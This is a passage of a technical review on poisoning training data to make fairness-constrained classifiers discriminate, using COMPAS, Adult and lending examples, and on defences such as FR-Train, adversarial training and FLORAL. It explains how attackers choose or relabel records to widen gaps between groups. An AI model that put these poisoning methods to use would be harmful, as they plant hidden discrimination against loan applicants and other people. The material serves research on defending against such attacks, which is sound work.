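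The attacks targeted logistic regression models under an equalized odds constraint. The researchers enforced the limit during training for δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. For exact equality, they used a method from Hardt and colleagues that randomly changes some of a trained model's decisions. The table gives accuracy and the equalized odds difference on clean COMPAS test data, averaged over 100 runs with a poisoning budget of 0.1.

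| Training data | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7%, gap 0.21 | 94.0%, gap 0.11 | 93.5%, gap 0.06 | 87.4%, gap 0.07 |
| Sampling, designed for an unconstrained model | 87.6%, gap 0.26 | 81.5%, gap 0.19 | 78.0%, gap 0.30 | 70.8%, gap 0.27 |
| Sampling, designed for a constrained model | – | 80.6%, gap 0.29 | 73.1%, gap 0.37 | 71.6%, gap 0.53 |
| Labelling, designed for an unconstrained model | 84.8%, gap 0.28 | 76.3%, gap 0.13 | 73.3%, gap 0.19 | 68.3%, gap 0.25 |
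| Labelling, designed for a constrained model | – | 77.6%, gap 0.28 | 71.0%, gap 0.39 | 70.1%, gap 0.55 |

On clean data, tightening the constraint from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and nearly halved the gap. Under the attacks designed for constrained models, the same change lowered accuracy by about seven points and widened the gap by roughly a tenth. The model with the tighter limit was then less fair than a model with no constraint. This happened even in the sampling attack, where the attacker added only genuine records.

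The constraint still gave some protection against an attacker who did not expect it. When Chang and colleagues designed the false labels for an unconstrained model, all three constrained models had smaller gaps than the unconstrained one, although they were less accurate. When the attack used sampling instead of false labels, only the loosest constraint helped.

These accuracy figures come from unusually easy data. Logistic regression is only 67 percent accurate on the full COMPAS file, so the researchers removed the 40 percent of records that were hardest to predict from the training and test data. The removed records went into the attacker's pool, where they made up 2,112 of the 2,639 candidates. The attacker could therefore choose from many misleading cases that the clean training data no longer contained.

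Results on the Adult dataset were weaker and less regular. Adversarial sampling hardly reduced accuracy. The worst labelling attack cut it from 94 to 81 percent at δ = 0.01, about what a model would score by always predicting the more common label. But the gap did not grow steadily as the constraint tightened. Flipping the labels of random records produced a gap of 0.24 at the same δ, slightly wider than any deliberate attack produced. Unfairness on this dataset may come more from false labels in general than from careful selection of records.

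### Why the poison goes to the smallest group

The attack on COMPAS mostly chose records from the smaller racial group that had the rarer label. That subgroup made up 7.2 percent of the 2,111 clean training records, or about 152 people. The larger group had about 671 people with the same label. A budget of 0.1 gives the attacker 211 records to place.

Suppose the model is right about 90 percent of the genuine people in both subgroups and wrong about every poisoned record.

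| Where the 211 records go | Measured rate, smaller group | Measured rate, larger group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 137 of 152 = 90% | 604 of 882 = 68% | 22 points |
| Smaller group | 137 of 363 = 38% | 604 of 671 = 90% | 52 points |

The same number of poisoned records opens a gap more than twice as wide in the smaller group. To close the gap by classifying the larger group less accurately, the model would have to misclassify about 350 more people in that group, which is more than the 211 records the attacker added. The model could instead fit the poisoned labels, but it would then misclassify real people who resemble those records.

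Chang and colleagues saw signs of both. Unconstrained models gave almost none of the poisoned points the attacker's labels. Models constrained with δ = 0.01 matched about a fifth of those labels at a budget of 0.1 and nearly two fifths at 0.2. The constrained models also lost more accuracy on the larger group, whereas the unconstrained models lost more on the smaller one. A lender trying to protect a minority could therefore misjudge more customers in the majority if its data is poisoned.

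The attack depends on having enough suitable records. In the Adult experiments, the smallest subgroup was women with high incomes, and the pool had only enough of them for a budget of 0.077. With sampling, the attack got no stronger above that budget, because the attacker had to choose from other subgroups.

The different attack in Ruiz Guinazu's thesis also disturbed only the models with fairness constraints.

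### Equalized odds compared with statistical parity

Chang and colleagues tested only equalized odds. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, also tested statistical parity (called demographic parity in the theoretical literature). They added an attack that changes one yes-or-no feature in a record, and a setting that lets the attacker choose between damaging accuracy and damaging fairness. They also scored each candidate poison record in combination with those already chosen, rather than as if many copies of it were added.

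The table shows the gap on COMPAS test data when the attacker targeted only fairness, with a budget of 0.1. The models were support vector machines, and the figures are averages of five runs. The gap is the equalized odds difference in the first two columns and the statistical parity difference in the last two.

| Attack | Equalized odds, δ = 0.12 | Equalized odds, δ = 0.05 | Statistical parity, δ = 0.12 | Statistical parity, δ = 0.05 |
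|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 0.082 | 0.175 | 0.095 |
| Sampling | 0.126 | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.099 |
| Labelling | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| Changed features | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.246 | 0.159 |

Under equalized odds, a tighter limit made the model less fair when the attack used sampling or labelling, as Chang and colleagues had also found. A tighter limit on statistical parity narrowed the gap under every attack, and sampling and labelling then did almost no damage to fairness. However, even without an attack, tightening the parity limit reduced accuracy from 89 to 77 percent.

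Changing features produced the widest gaps. Under equalized odds it lowered accuracy by only four or five percentage points, so it would be the best of the three for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Small sampling budgets were enough to reduce accuracy. With δ = 0.07 and an attacker who mainly wanted to lower accuracy, a budget of 0.025 cut accuracy from 95 to 88 percent, and a budget of 0.05 cut it to 82 percent. The gap between groups did not widen at either budget.

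Van and colleagues also ran the earlier sampling attack by Chang and colleagues. At δ = 0.1, the model's accuracy was 82 percent, close to the 81 percent Chang and colleagues had reported, but the fairness gap was 0.07 instead of 0.29. The type of model may explain part of the difference. The loss of accuracy seems more dependable than any particular figure for the loss of fairness.

### A limit on every training method

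A cleverer training method might resist these particular attacks. However, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that no method can be safe in every case. Their attacker knows the true population and the training method, and can replace a randomly chosen share α of the training records with anything. (Replacing 5 percent corresponds to a budget of about 0.053.)

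Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For some sets of candidate models, whatever method the lender uses to choose among them, there is a population and an attack that do the following with a probability of at least one half. They make the chosen model's statistical parity difference exceed that of the best candidate by at least

min{ α / (2 × P₀ × P₁ × (1 − α)), 1 }

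and its error rate by at least

min{ α / (1 − α), 2 × P₀ × P₁ }

The first bound grows as the smaller group shrinks:

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap, 1% of records replaced | Extra gap, 5% of records replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 1 |

Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker replaces the same share of it.

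The proof uses two worlds that the attacker makes impossible to tell apart. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 26 of them live in each of two districts, North and South. In the first world, those in North belong to group B and would repay, while those in South belong to group A and would default. In the second world, the districts are swapped. The lender must choose between a model that approves North and refuses South and one that does the reverse. The attacker replaces 5 percent of the records with ones typical of the other world, so the training file is the same in both worlds and the lender can only guess.

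Elsewhere in this example, everybody in group A repays, everybody in group B defaults, and both models classify them correctly. The right model therefore approves 97 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B, a gap of 0.71. The wrong model approves all of group A and nobody from group B, a gap of 1. The difference between the two gaps is the 0.29 in the table.

The bound describes an extreme case, in which the lender has only two candidate models and even the better one treats the groups very differently. If the lender could take group membership into account, it would see that group B repays and group A defaults in both districts. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a model that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair on any data, so the bound cannot apply when such a model is among the candidates.

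Two further results concern hidden discrimination more directly. In some cases, an attacker can leave the model as accurate as the best candidate and still add at least α / (2P₀) to the statistical parity difference. If the attacker replaces 5 percent of the records (α) and the smaller group is 10 percent of the population (P₀), that is 0.25. For equal opportunity, the added gap depends on the share of the population that both belongs to the smaller group and would repay. If 60 percent of the group would repay, that share is 6 percent, and the added gap can be at least 0.44. This fits the experiments of Chang and colleagues, in which the poisoned records were placed in the smallest combination of group and label.

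Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that methods which minimize a weighted sum of errors and the measured gap perform within constant factors of the best possible against such attackers. But those factors are large. If an attacker replaces 5 percent of the records and a group makes up 10 percent of the data, the guaranteed limit on the extra gap is above 1, which is already the largest gap possible.

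The lower bounds apply to every training method, with or without a fairness constraint. They show that poisoning can make unfairness unavoidable, but not that a constraint makes a model easier to poison.

### What randomized decisions can repair

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) studies how much accuracy a lender loses by requiring exact fairness on the poisoned data. The lender may use a randomized classifier, which usually follows an ordinary model but sometimes ignores it and flips a biased coin. The coin's bias can differ between groups.

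Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 real applicants in the smaller group, and 60 percent of the larger group. An attacker adds 20 fake applicants whom the model approves, which raises the smaller group's measured approval rate to 80 of 120, or 67 percent. The lender can restore statistical parity by randomly refusing one in ten of the approved applicants in that group, which leaves 72 approvals among 120, or 60 percent. This changes only about six decisions about real people. If the lender couldn't refuse applicants at random, it might have to switch to a much worse model.

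Blum and colleagues prove that the extra error under statistical parity is at most 2α / (1 − α), or about 2 percent when the attacker controls 1 percent of the data, however small the smaller group is. The cost depends heavily on the definition of fairness:

| Definition | What it requires | Extra error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | Proportional to α |
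| Calibration | In each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, and so on | At most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Does not shrink with α |
| Predictive parity | Among approved applicants, equal shares who repay | Does not shrink with α |
| Minimax error | The lowest possible error for the worst-off group | Does not shrink with α |
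| Parity calibration | Calibration, with each score equally common in both groups | Does not shrink with α |

An error proportional to α is the best anyone can achieve against this attacker even without a fairness constraint, so statistical parity and calibration add little vulnerability by this measure. (The result for calibration assumes that the lender can redraw its score bands after the attack.)

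Equal opportunity is harder to protect. In a hypothetical file of 10,000 loans, 10 percent of borrowers are in group B, and half the borrowers in each group repay. An attacker replaces 100 records, or 1 percent of the file, with invented members of group B who look exactly like its defaulters but are recorded as having repaid. These make up 17 percent of group B's apparent repayers. If the model approves them, it must also approve group B's real defaulters, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points. If it refuses them, it must also refuse 17 percent of group A's repayers to keep approval rates equal among repayers, which lowers accuracy by nearly eight points.

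Equalized odds can fail completely as a protection. If only 100 of the 10,000 borrowers belong to group B, the attacker can add a copy of each with the opposite label. Every profile in group B then appears once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, so any model approves the same share of both. Equalized odds now requires the model to approve equal shares of repayers and defaulters in group A too. If half of group A repays, half the decisions about it are wrong. Randomizing decisions does not help, because the lender has lost the information it would need. No lender would use such a model, so this attack suits sabotage better than hidden discrimination.

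Blum and colleagues present their results as more optimistic than those of Konstantinov and Lampert, who they say proved an accuracy loss that does not shrink with α. Even under statistical parity, though, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is proportional to α when α is small. The unfairness can still be large, and randomizing decisions does not remove it. In the example with 120 applicants, the file shows equal approval rates, but the lender now approves 54 percent of real applicants in the smaller group and 60 percent in the larger one. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can stay high while the data on the smaller group becomes almost useless.

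A lender may not be able to use this remedy anyway, because it has to treat applicants differently according to their group.

### Why exact equalized odds is so fragile

*Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) suggests that equalized odds is fragile even without an attack. It compares two sources of information with the same average amount of random error. The first is equally unreliable for both groups, while the second is perfect for one group and twice as unreliable as the first for the other. A decision maker with no fairness constraint can do equally well with either source, but one bound by exact equalized odds must ignore the information from the second.

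Suppose a credit report is always right for group A and wrong 20 percent of the time for group B, and the lender does not use group membership. It approves a share u of people with good reports and a share v of people with bad ones. Its true positive rate is u in group A and 0.8u + 0.2v in group B, so the gap is 0.2 × (u − v). The gap in false positive rates is the same size. Both gaps are zero only if u equals v, which means the report has no effect on approval.

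Allowing a small gap helps. With δ = 0.1, u can exceed v by up to 0.5, so the lender could approve 90 percent of people with good reports and 40 percent of those with bad ones. With δ = 0.01, u can exceed v by at most 0.05, and the report is nearly useless. An attacker who adds false labels mainly to one group creates the same kind of imbalance, which may partly explain why tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 did so much damage on COMPAS.

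## Can adversarial training remove a planted correlation?

A fairness constraint works only if the lender knows which groups to compare, and an attacker can falsify the records used in the comparison. To defend against their own attack, Hayes and Ohrimenko proposed a method that does not require knowing which group or label the attacker chose. They call it adversarial training, a name also used for perturbation training, which is a different defence against evasion attacks.

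Their method is a form of adversary-network training, which does not change the inputs. It adds a second network, trained to infer something from the model's outputs, and trains the model to predict accurately while making that inference as hard as possible. Fairness researchers mostly use it to hide a protected attribute. If no network can infer a borrower's sex from the model's risk estimates, those estimates must follow the same distribution for men and women, so approval rates will be equal at any cut-off.

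### Hiding which lender supplied a record

In Hayes and Ohrimenko's version, the second network predicts which party supplied each record. They reason that a planted link appears only in the dishonest party's records. If the joint model learns the link, its outputs on those records should differ from its outputs on others, making their source easier to predict. Training then pushes the model to remove the difference. The server already has the source of each record, so it needs no list of suspected parties or attributes.

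Training solves this problem:

min over θ_f, max over θ_g of [ c × L_g − L_f ]

Here θ_f are the weights of the main model and θ_g those of the second network. L_f and L_g are their log-likelihoods, meaning the average logarithm of the probability that each network gives to the correct answer. Both are at most zero, and higher is better. The second network is trained to raise L_g, while the main model is trained to raise L_f and lower L_g. The constant c sets how much hiding the party matters compared with predicting well. Hayes and Ohrimenko set it to 3, a value at which training converged on all their datasets.

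Setting c to 3 heavily penalizes outputs that reveal the lender. With ten equally large lenders, a second network that learns nothing gives each lender a probability of 10 percent, so L_g is ln 0.1 = −2.30. If the model's outputs let the network give the correct lender a probability of 20 percent every time, L_g rises to −1.61. With c at 3, this increase adds 2.08 to the total that the model is trained to minimize. A credit model that gave every borrower a 50 percent chance of default would add only 0.69 through its poor predictions. The model can therefore lower this total by sacrificing a lot of accuracy to avoid a modest leak.

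### Results on contaminated records

The experiments used the same three datasets as the attack. On all three, the defended joint model had much lower contamination accuracy than the undefended one, and higher validation accuracy than either the undefended model or a model trained on one party's data. On Adult, its contamination accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on an honest party's records, regardless of how much of the pool the attacker contaminated. The defence worked about equally well when the attacker tied being Black to high education instead of low.

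The main comparison on the Adult and UCI Credit Card datasets used a contamination level of 10 percent, which meant that every record in the attacker's file had the targeted attribute values and the chosen label. This made the file about as easy as possible to distinguish from the others.

In a harder test, several parties colluded. To counter this, Hayes and Ohrimenko trained the main model to make the second network spread its probability evenly over all the parties. The defence still reduced contamination accuracy on Adult when seven of the ten parties were malicious. However, the total number of false records stayed the same, so at a contamination level of 5 percent, the seven parties shared 1,000 false records, or about 143 in each file of 2,000.

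These tests measured contamination accuracy and overall accuracy, but not the gap between groups.

### When honest lenders have different customers

Honest parties' records can also differ from one another. To see whether the defence would harm such parties, Hayes and Ohrimenko divided Adult by occupation into nine parties and left all the data uncontaminated. Validation accuracy was 0.709 with the defence and 0.715 without it. They also trained another network to identify the party from the finished model's outputs. This network was right 64.2 percent of the time without the defence and 19.3 percent with it, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

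The defence therefore reduced accuracy only slightly and made it much harder to work out which party a record belonged to, which is useful for privacy. But the outputs still contained some information about the party, so the trained model did not meet the condition required for the paper's theoretical guarantee.

The loss of accuracy could be greater in lending. Suppose 10 percent of one bank's borrowers default and 30 percent of another's do. An accurate model will give the second bank's customers higher risk estimates, which reveals where they came from. To hide the bank completely, the model would have to produce the same distribution of estimates for both banks. This is statistical parity with banks in place of men and women, and it has the same weakness of treating a real difference in risk as something to remove. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a model that is both fully accurate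 and uninformative about the party may not exist, so they weight the two goals.

### What the theorem proves

The guarantee uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. H(Q) is the uncertainty about which party supplied a record, and H(Q | F) is what remains after seeing the model's output F. Z stands for the contaminated data. The theorem has two conditions:

H(Z | Q) = 0 and H(Q | F) = H(Q)

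The first condition is that knowing the party is enough to determine the contamination. The second is that the output contains no information about the party. When both hold, the output is statistically independent of the contamination. Hayes and Ohrimenko conclude that the model learns only trends common to all the parties, and therefore nothing from the contaminated records.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support that conclusion. If the party determines Z, an output that reveals nothing about the party also reveals nothing about Z. Nobody can then tell from an output whether the record came from the dishonest bank, but that bank's records may still have changed the model.

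The paper also proves that an ideal solution, if one exists, is an optimal classifier for the pooled data, which includes the false records. If single men default more often in that data than in reality, the classifier will overestimate their risk.

The first condition is also stricter than it looks. If a bank falsifies half its file, a record from that bank has an even chance of being false, so the condition fails if Z marks individual false records. It holds if the bank falsifies its whole file, or if Z only identifies which bank was dishonest.

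### A planted link that the second network cannot see

The ten-lender example shows how the defence could fail completely. This argument is not in Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper, and no later work seems to have tested or criticized their defence.

Ten lenders each have 400 single men and 1,600 other borrowers, with the same mix of incomes and debts. One lender relabels its 320 single men who repaid as defaulters and changes nothing else. An ordinary model trained on the pooled data estimates a default risk of 28 percent for single men and 20 percent for everybody else. It produces 400 estimates of 28 percent and 1,600 of 20 percent for every lender, including the dishonest one. The second network receives only these estimates, so it can do no better than chance at identifying which lender they came from.

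The same is true of any other model the server might train. A model's output depends on a borrower's features, which have the same distribution at all ten lenders. The output therefore contains no information about which lender the borrower came from, as the theorem requires. The term c × L_g stays at 3 × −2.30 = −6.91 whatever the model learns, so minimizing the total is the same as ordinary training, and a lender with a cut-off of 25 percent still refuses single men with ordinary finances.

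The published attack is easier to counter because it overwrites features as well as labels. With a budget of 1,000 records, the dishonest lender's file would contain about 1,200 supposed single men, compared with 400 in each honest file. If the model gave single men a higher risk than everybody else, a quarter of its high estimates would fall on the dishonest lender's records, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The second network can detect that, and the model can hide it by giving single men the same estimates as other people. This probably explains much of the defence's success. An attacker who knew about the defence could switch to changing only labels.

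One possible fix is to give the second network each record's label as well as the model's estimate. In the ten-lender example, 1,120 single men are labeled "defaulted", and 400 of them (36 percent) come from the dishonest lender. Among other defaulters, that lender's share is 10 percent. As long as the model gives single men a distinct estimate, the second network can use this difference to help predict which lender a record came from, so training would push the model to stop giving them one. Hayes and Ohrimenko did not test this version.

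### FR-Train: comparing predictions with clean records

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, give the adversary more to work with, but their method requires a small set of records that the lender can trust. It trains a classifier against two other networks at once and minimizes

L₁ + λ₁ × L₂ + λ₂ × L₃

L₁ is the classifier's ordinary prediction loss. L₂ measures how well one network can infer the protected attribute from the predictions, so reducing it brings the groups' approval rates together. L₃ measures how well another network can distinguish training records paired with the classifier's predictions from clean records paired with their labels. FR-Train also uses this network's output to give more weight to training records that look clean.

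The ten-lender attack would create a discrepancy that this network could detect. In the clean records, 20 percent of single men default, while the classifier trained on the poisoned pool predicts 28 percent. The network receives the features, the prediction and a trustworthy point of comparison, whereas Hayes and Ohrimenko's second network receives only the prediction.

Roh and colleagues tested FR-Train by flipping 10 percent of the training labels, all for people of one sex. The table gives the disparate impact ratio and accuracy on clean test data. Label bias correction reweights records to undo suspected bias in the labels. Adversarial debiasing trains the model with an adversary network, but only to try to hide the protected attribute.

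| Method | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, poisoned | Adult, clean | Adult, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.465, 67.4% | 0.454, 63.1% | 0.328, 84.7% | 0.189, 81.9% |
| Fairness constraint | 0.777, 68.2% | 0.794, 61.2% | 0.825, 82.6% | 0.741, 80.1% |
| Label bias correction | 0.866, 67.1% | 0.838, 67.1% | 0.825, 82.5% | 0.760, 79.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.846, 68.0% | 0.813, 57.0% | 0.850, 76.7% | 0.755, 56.3% |
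| FR-Train | 0.838, 67.6% | 0.846, 67.0% | 0.828, 82.4% | 0.847, 80.9% |

FR-Train kept nearly all its accuracy and lost no fairness by this measure. Adversarial debiasing was only 56.3 percent accurate on poisoned Adult data, far below the 75 percent that a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody. Hiding the protected attribute is evidently not enough when the labels are false.

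Roh and colleagues repeated the poisoned tests with ten random seeds. On COMPAS, FR-Train had no real advantage over label bias correction, and its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.3 percent compared with 67.1 percent. On Adult, FR-Train still beat the alternatives, with an average accuracy of 79.6 percent and a ratio of 0.871.

In FR-Train, the network that hides the protected attribute made approval rates more equal, while comparing predictions with clean records helped the classifier stay accurate. Without that network, the ratio on poisoned COMPAS data was only 0.420 and accuracy was 63.2 percent, much like unprotected logistic regression. Without the comparison with clean records, the ratio was 0.802 but accuracy fell to 58.0 percent. The experiments therefore do not establish that the comparison removed a planted correlation.

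Equal approval rates can also hide other differences. Roh and colleagues list FR-Train's correct and incorrect predictions on Adult by sex, so the true positive rates can be calculated. Among people who had high incomes, the model identified 272 of 385 women (71 percent) but only 837 of 2,265 men (37 percent). The equal opportunity difference is 0.34, even though the disparate impact ratio of 0.847 passes the four-fifths rule. A lender with these rates would approve creditworthy men about half as often as creditworthy women.

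FR-Train remained effective as the amount of poison increased. On synthetic data, with clean records equal to 10 percent of the training set, raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 40 percent lowered the ratio from 0.827 to 0.765, while accuracy stayed near 81 percent. With no poison, the ratio was 0.818. FR-Train still worked with half as many clean records, but when they equaled only 0.1 percent of the training set (around two records), using them did more harm than good unless the researchers reduced their weight.

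### Where clean records might come from

For COMPAS and Adult, Roh and colleagues built the clean set by paying online workers three cents per answer to judge each record. They asked, for example, whether a person with certain characteristics was likely to earn at least $50,000, and averaged up to 11 answers. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the real labels. Using real labels instead raised FR-Train's ratio from 0.846 to 0.899 on COMPAS and from 0.847 to 0.864 on Adult, with almost no change in accuracy.

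This would be a risky way to collect lending data. Workers who believe single men are unreliable would label the clean set accordingly, and FR-Train would treat those labels as correct. A lender would do better to use repayment records that it collected itself and that no outside party could alter. Lenders that pool their data would also have to agree on whose records to trust.

### Small changes to the training data

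Perturbation training can defend against some kinds of poisoning, though they differ a lot from contamination. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied "delusive" attackers, who slightly change the features of training records and leave the labels correct. They prove that if the attacker moves each record by no more than a distance ε, then for any model

error on the original data ≤ worst-case error on the poisoned data

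where the worst case allows each poisoned record to move by up to ε. If an attacker has changed every stated income by at most $2,000, each true income lies within $2,000 of the recorded one. A model that gives the right answer for every income in that range is therefore right about the true income too. Perturbation training reduces exactly this worst-case error.

The proof treats a changed label as an infinitely large change, so it does not cover contamination attacks.

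Adversarial training works well within its limits. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack added the same faint pattern to every training picture in a class. An ordinary model learned the patterns instead of the objects, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.6 to 9.4 percent. With adversarial training, accuracy was 86.4 percent. Adversarial training on clean data gave 85.2 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for ordinary training, so a lender that used this defence when nobody was attacking would lose accuracy.

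Those faint patterns are planted correlations too, but they are small, so a model can learn to ignore them when training varies each pixel a little. The difference between "single" and "married" is not small, because the category changes completely. Tao and colleagues show in another experiment that the method can also remove a large correlation if the defender knows where it is. They used pictures with a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. Ordinary models relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell to about 49 percent, no better than guessing, when the researchers randomized it. Small changes to the whole picture during training didn't help. Allowing unlimited changes to the digit and none to the photograph raised accuracy on the randomized pictures to between 89 and 91 percent.

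The equivalent in lending would be to vary sex and marital status freely during training. The model would learn to ignore those two columns, but a lender could get the same result more easily by deleting them. The model could still learn the planted correlation through addresses and spending habits.

Later attacks on image models showed further limits of adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons (2021)* found that it improved results on poisoned data but did not restore the accuracy of a clean model. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the training alone cut accuracy from 76 to 48 percent. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise (2021)* presented poison designed to defeat adversarial training, and the poison made it ineffective. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning (2022)*, allowing larger changes during training gradually neutralized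 the poison but sacrificed increasing amounts of accuracy.

### Practising on home-made poison

A defender can train a model to withstand poisoned training data rather than altered inputs. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) does this for attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. In each batch, the training code picks some pictures as stand-in victims and slightly alters others so that learning from them would push the model towards misclassifying the victims. It then trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

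In a test where 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials against an undefended model, which had 92 percent accuracy. Perturbation training cut the success rate to 5 percent but lowered accuracy to 78 percent. The method of Geiping and colleagues, which trains the model on poisoned examples made by the defender, cut the success rate to 10 percent and kept accuracy at 89 percent. Two filters that look for suspicious records stopped the attack in every trial and kept accuracy at 91 to 92 percent, although Geiping and colleagues note that this setting favors filters. When they trained models from scratch, their method protected the models much better than the filters did.

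The same approach might work for contamination. The training code could plant temporary links between random attributes and labels and teach the model to resist them. But the defender would know the correct labels only for the links they planted. The attacker's false labels would remain in the file, and the model would still be trained on them as if they were correct.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes FLORAL, a method that deals with false labels directly. It uses a support vector machine, in which a limited number of influential records determine the decision boundary. In each round, FLORAL finds those records, flips the labels of a few at random and adjusts the model. This makes the boundary depend less on any one label.

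FLORAL was compared with perturbation training on a simple synthetic dataset with two features. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, an undefended neural network ended with 78.7 percent accuracy, compared with 85.3 percent for perturbation training and 86.5 percent for FLORAL. With 25 percent flipped, perturbation training hardly helped, ending with 65.5 percent accuracy, compared with 64.7 percent for the undefended network and 76.8 percent for FLORAL.

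FLORAL's gains on more realistic data came mostly from the type of model. On film reviews with 40 percent of the labels flipped, a language model scored 77.2 percent and FLORAL 86.4, but an ordinary support vector machine using the language model's features scored 85.8. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected between 25 and 35 percent of the poisoned labels. The ten-lender attack would be a different test because it flips only 1.6 percent of the labels, all for one group and all in the same direction.

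### Which tests measured discrimination

| Defence | What the attacker changed | What the attacker wanted | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the party, Hayes and Ohrimenko | Attributes and labels | A false link | Contamination accuracy and overall accuracy |
| FR-Train, Roh and colleagues | Labels for one sex | More errors | Disparate impact ratio and accuracy |
| Perturbation training, Tao and colleagues | Features, slightly | More errors | Accuracy |
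| Home-made poison, Geiping and colleagues | Pictures, slightly | One wrong answer, or a backdoor | Attack success and accuracy |
| FLORAL, Bal and colleagues | Labels | More errors | Accuracy |

Only the FR-Train experiments measured a gap between groups, and their attacker chose the flips that would reduce accuracy most. The ratio for ordinary logistic regression fell sharply on Adult but barely changed on COMPAS, so the attack did not reliably cause discrimination. None of these papers tested its defence against attacks that choose records to widen the gap, such as those of Solans and colleagues or Chan and Tong.

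### Perturbation training can widen gaps

Tao and colleagues warn that perturbation training may increase differences in accuracy between groups. Most of the evidence concerns types of picture rather than groups of people. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each class. Perturbation training raised the error rate on clean pictures of cats from 11.3 to 34.8 percent, but on cars only from 1.8 to 6.1 percent. Cats were already among the hardest pictures to classify, and their protection against altered inputs also improved least.

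Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a lender scores borrowers on financial health. Repayers average +2 with a standard deviation of 1, defaulters average −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and there are equally many of each. The cut-off with the fewest errors is 0.34, which wrongly refuses 5 percent of repayers and wrongly approves 12 percent of defaulters. If the lender instead trains against applicants who can shift their score by 1 in either direction, the best cut-off moves to −0.24. On honest applications, this cut-off refuses only 1 percent of repayers but approves 19 percent of defaulters, the class that was already harder to predict.

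*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness (2020)* found gaps between classes across many datasets and kinds of model, which perturbation training seemed to widen. Adjusting the weight of each class narrowed the gaps but reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, such as varying the strength of the training attack by class, and were still working on the problem in 2026, according to *GF-Score (2026)*. In lending, the classes would be repayers and defaulters. A gap between them becomes discrimination only if it affects some groups of people more than others.

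Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured gaps between men and women in models trained on Adult without sex as an input and without poisoned data. On clean test data, perturbation training hardly changed the difference in the rate of favorable predictions, which fell from 18.95 to 18.48 percentage points for logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 for a small neural network. When the researchers attacked the models by altering the test inputs, the gap for logistic regression grew to 23.85 points without the training but only to 19.18 with it.

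On clean data, the equal opportunity difference worsened to the disadvantage of women, rising from 12.2 to 17.3 points for logistic regression and from 8.0 to 8.7 for the neural network. These are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so the increase is suggestive at best, though Rivas and Frank cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues that also found a worse equalized odds measure on the Adult dataset. Rivas and Frank roughly halved the gap in favorable predictions by adding an explicit limit on it, but the equal opportunity difference then reversed, and high-income men did worse than high-income women.

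Perturbation training left in place the existing gap in the Adult dataset, which came from the labels and features in the training data. A planted gap would come from the same sources, so the method would probably leave it in place too.

A bird-recognition test comes closer to a planted correlation. In its training data, 95 percent of land birds appear against land and 95 percent of water birds against water, so a model can use the background instead of the bird. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* compared ordinary image models with models that had already been adversarially trained, after teaching each to classify the birds. When the background was misleading, all ten models trained against image changes of limited total size lost more accuracy than the ordinary models. Six of the ten models trained against changes with a limit on each pixel also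 lost more accuracy than the ordinary models.

The same paper reports that a false link can make a model look more robust. The researchers gave most images in five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green tint. The more consistent the link between tint and class, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. A lender that tests robustness on held-out data from a poisoned dataset could therefore get its best results from the model that relies most on the planted link.

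## Can contaminated records be found and their effect undone?

A lender that cannot rely on training to ignore a planted link can look for the false records, remove them and retrain the model. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple checks against their own contamination attack.

### Three simple checks

The simplest check is to measure the finished model's precision for each label, meaning the share of its assignments of that label that are correct. A model that has learned to link being Black with the lowest education level will assign that level to many people who don't have it, so its precision for that level should drop. When 10 percent of the Adult pool was false, precision was clearly worse for the targeted level than for the others, but the difference faded with fewer false records. With 20 newsgroup topics, precision varied so much that a low figure was weak evidence of poisoning.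 Even when this check works, it reveals only the label the attacker chose, not the attribute linked to it.

The second check compares two parties' files with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts in a table are from what one would expect if both parties had the same mix of customers:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

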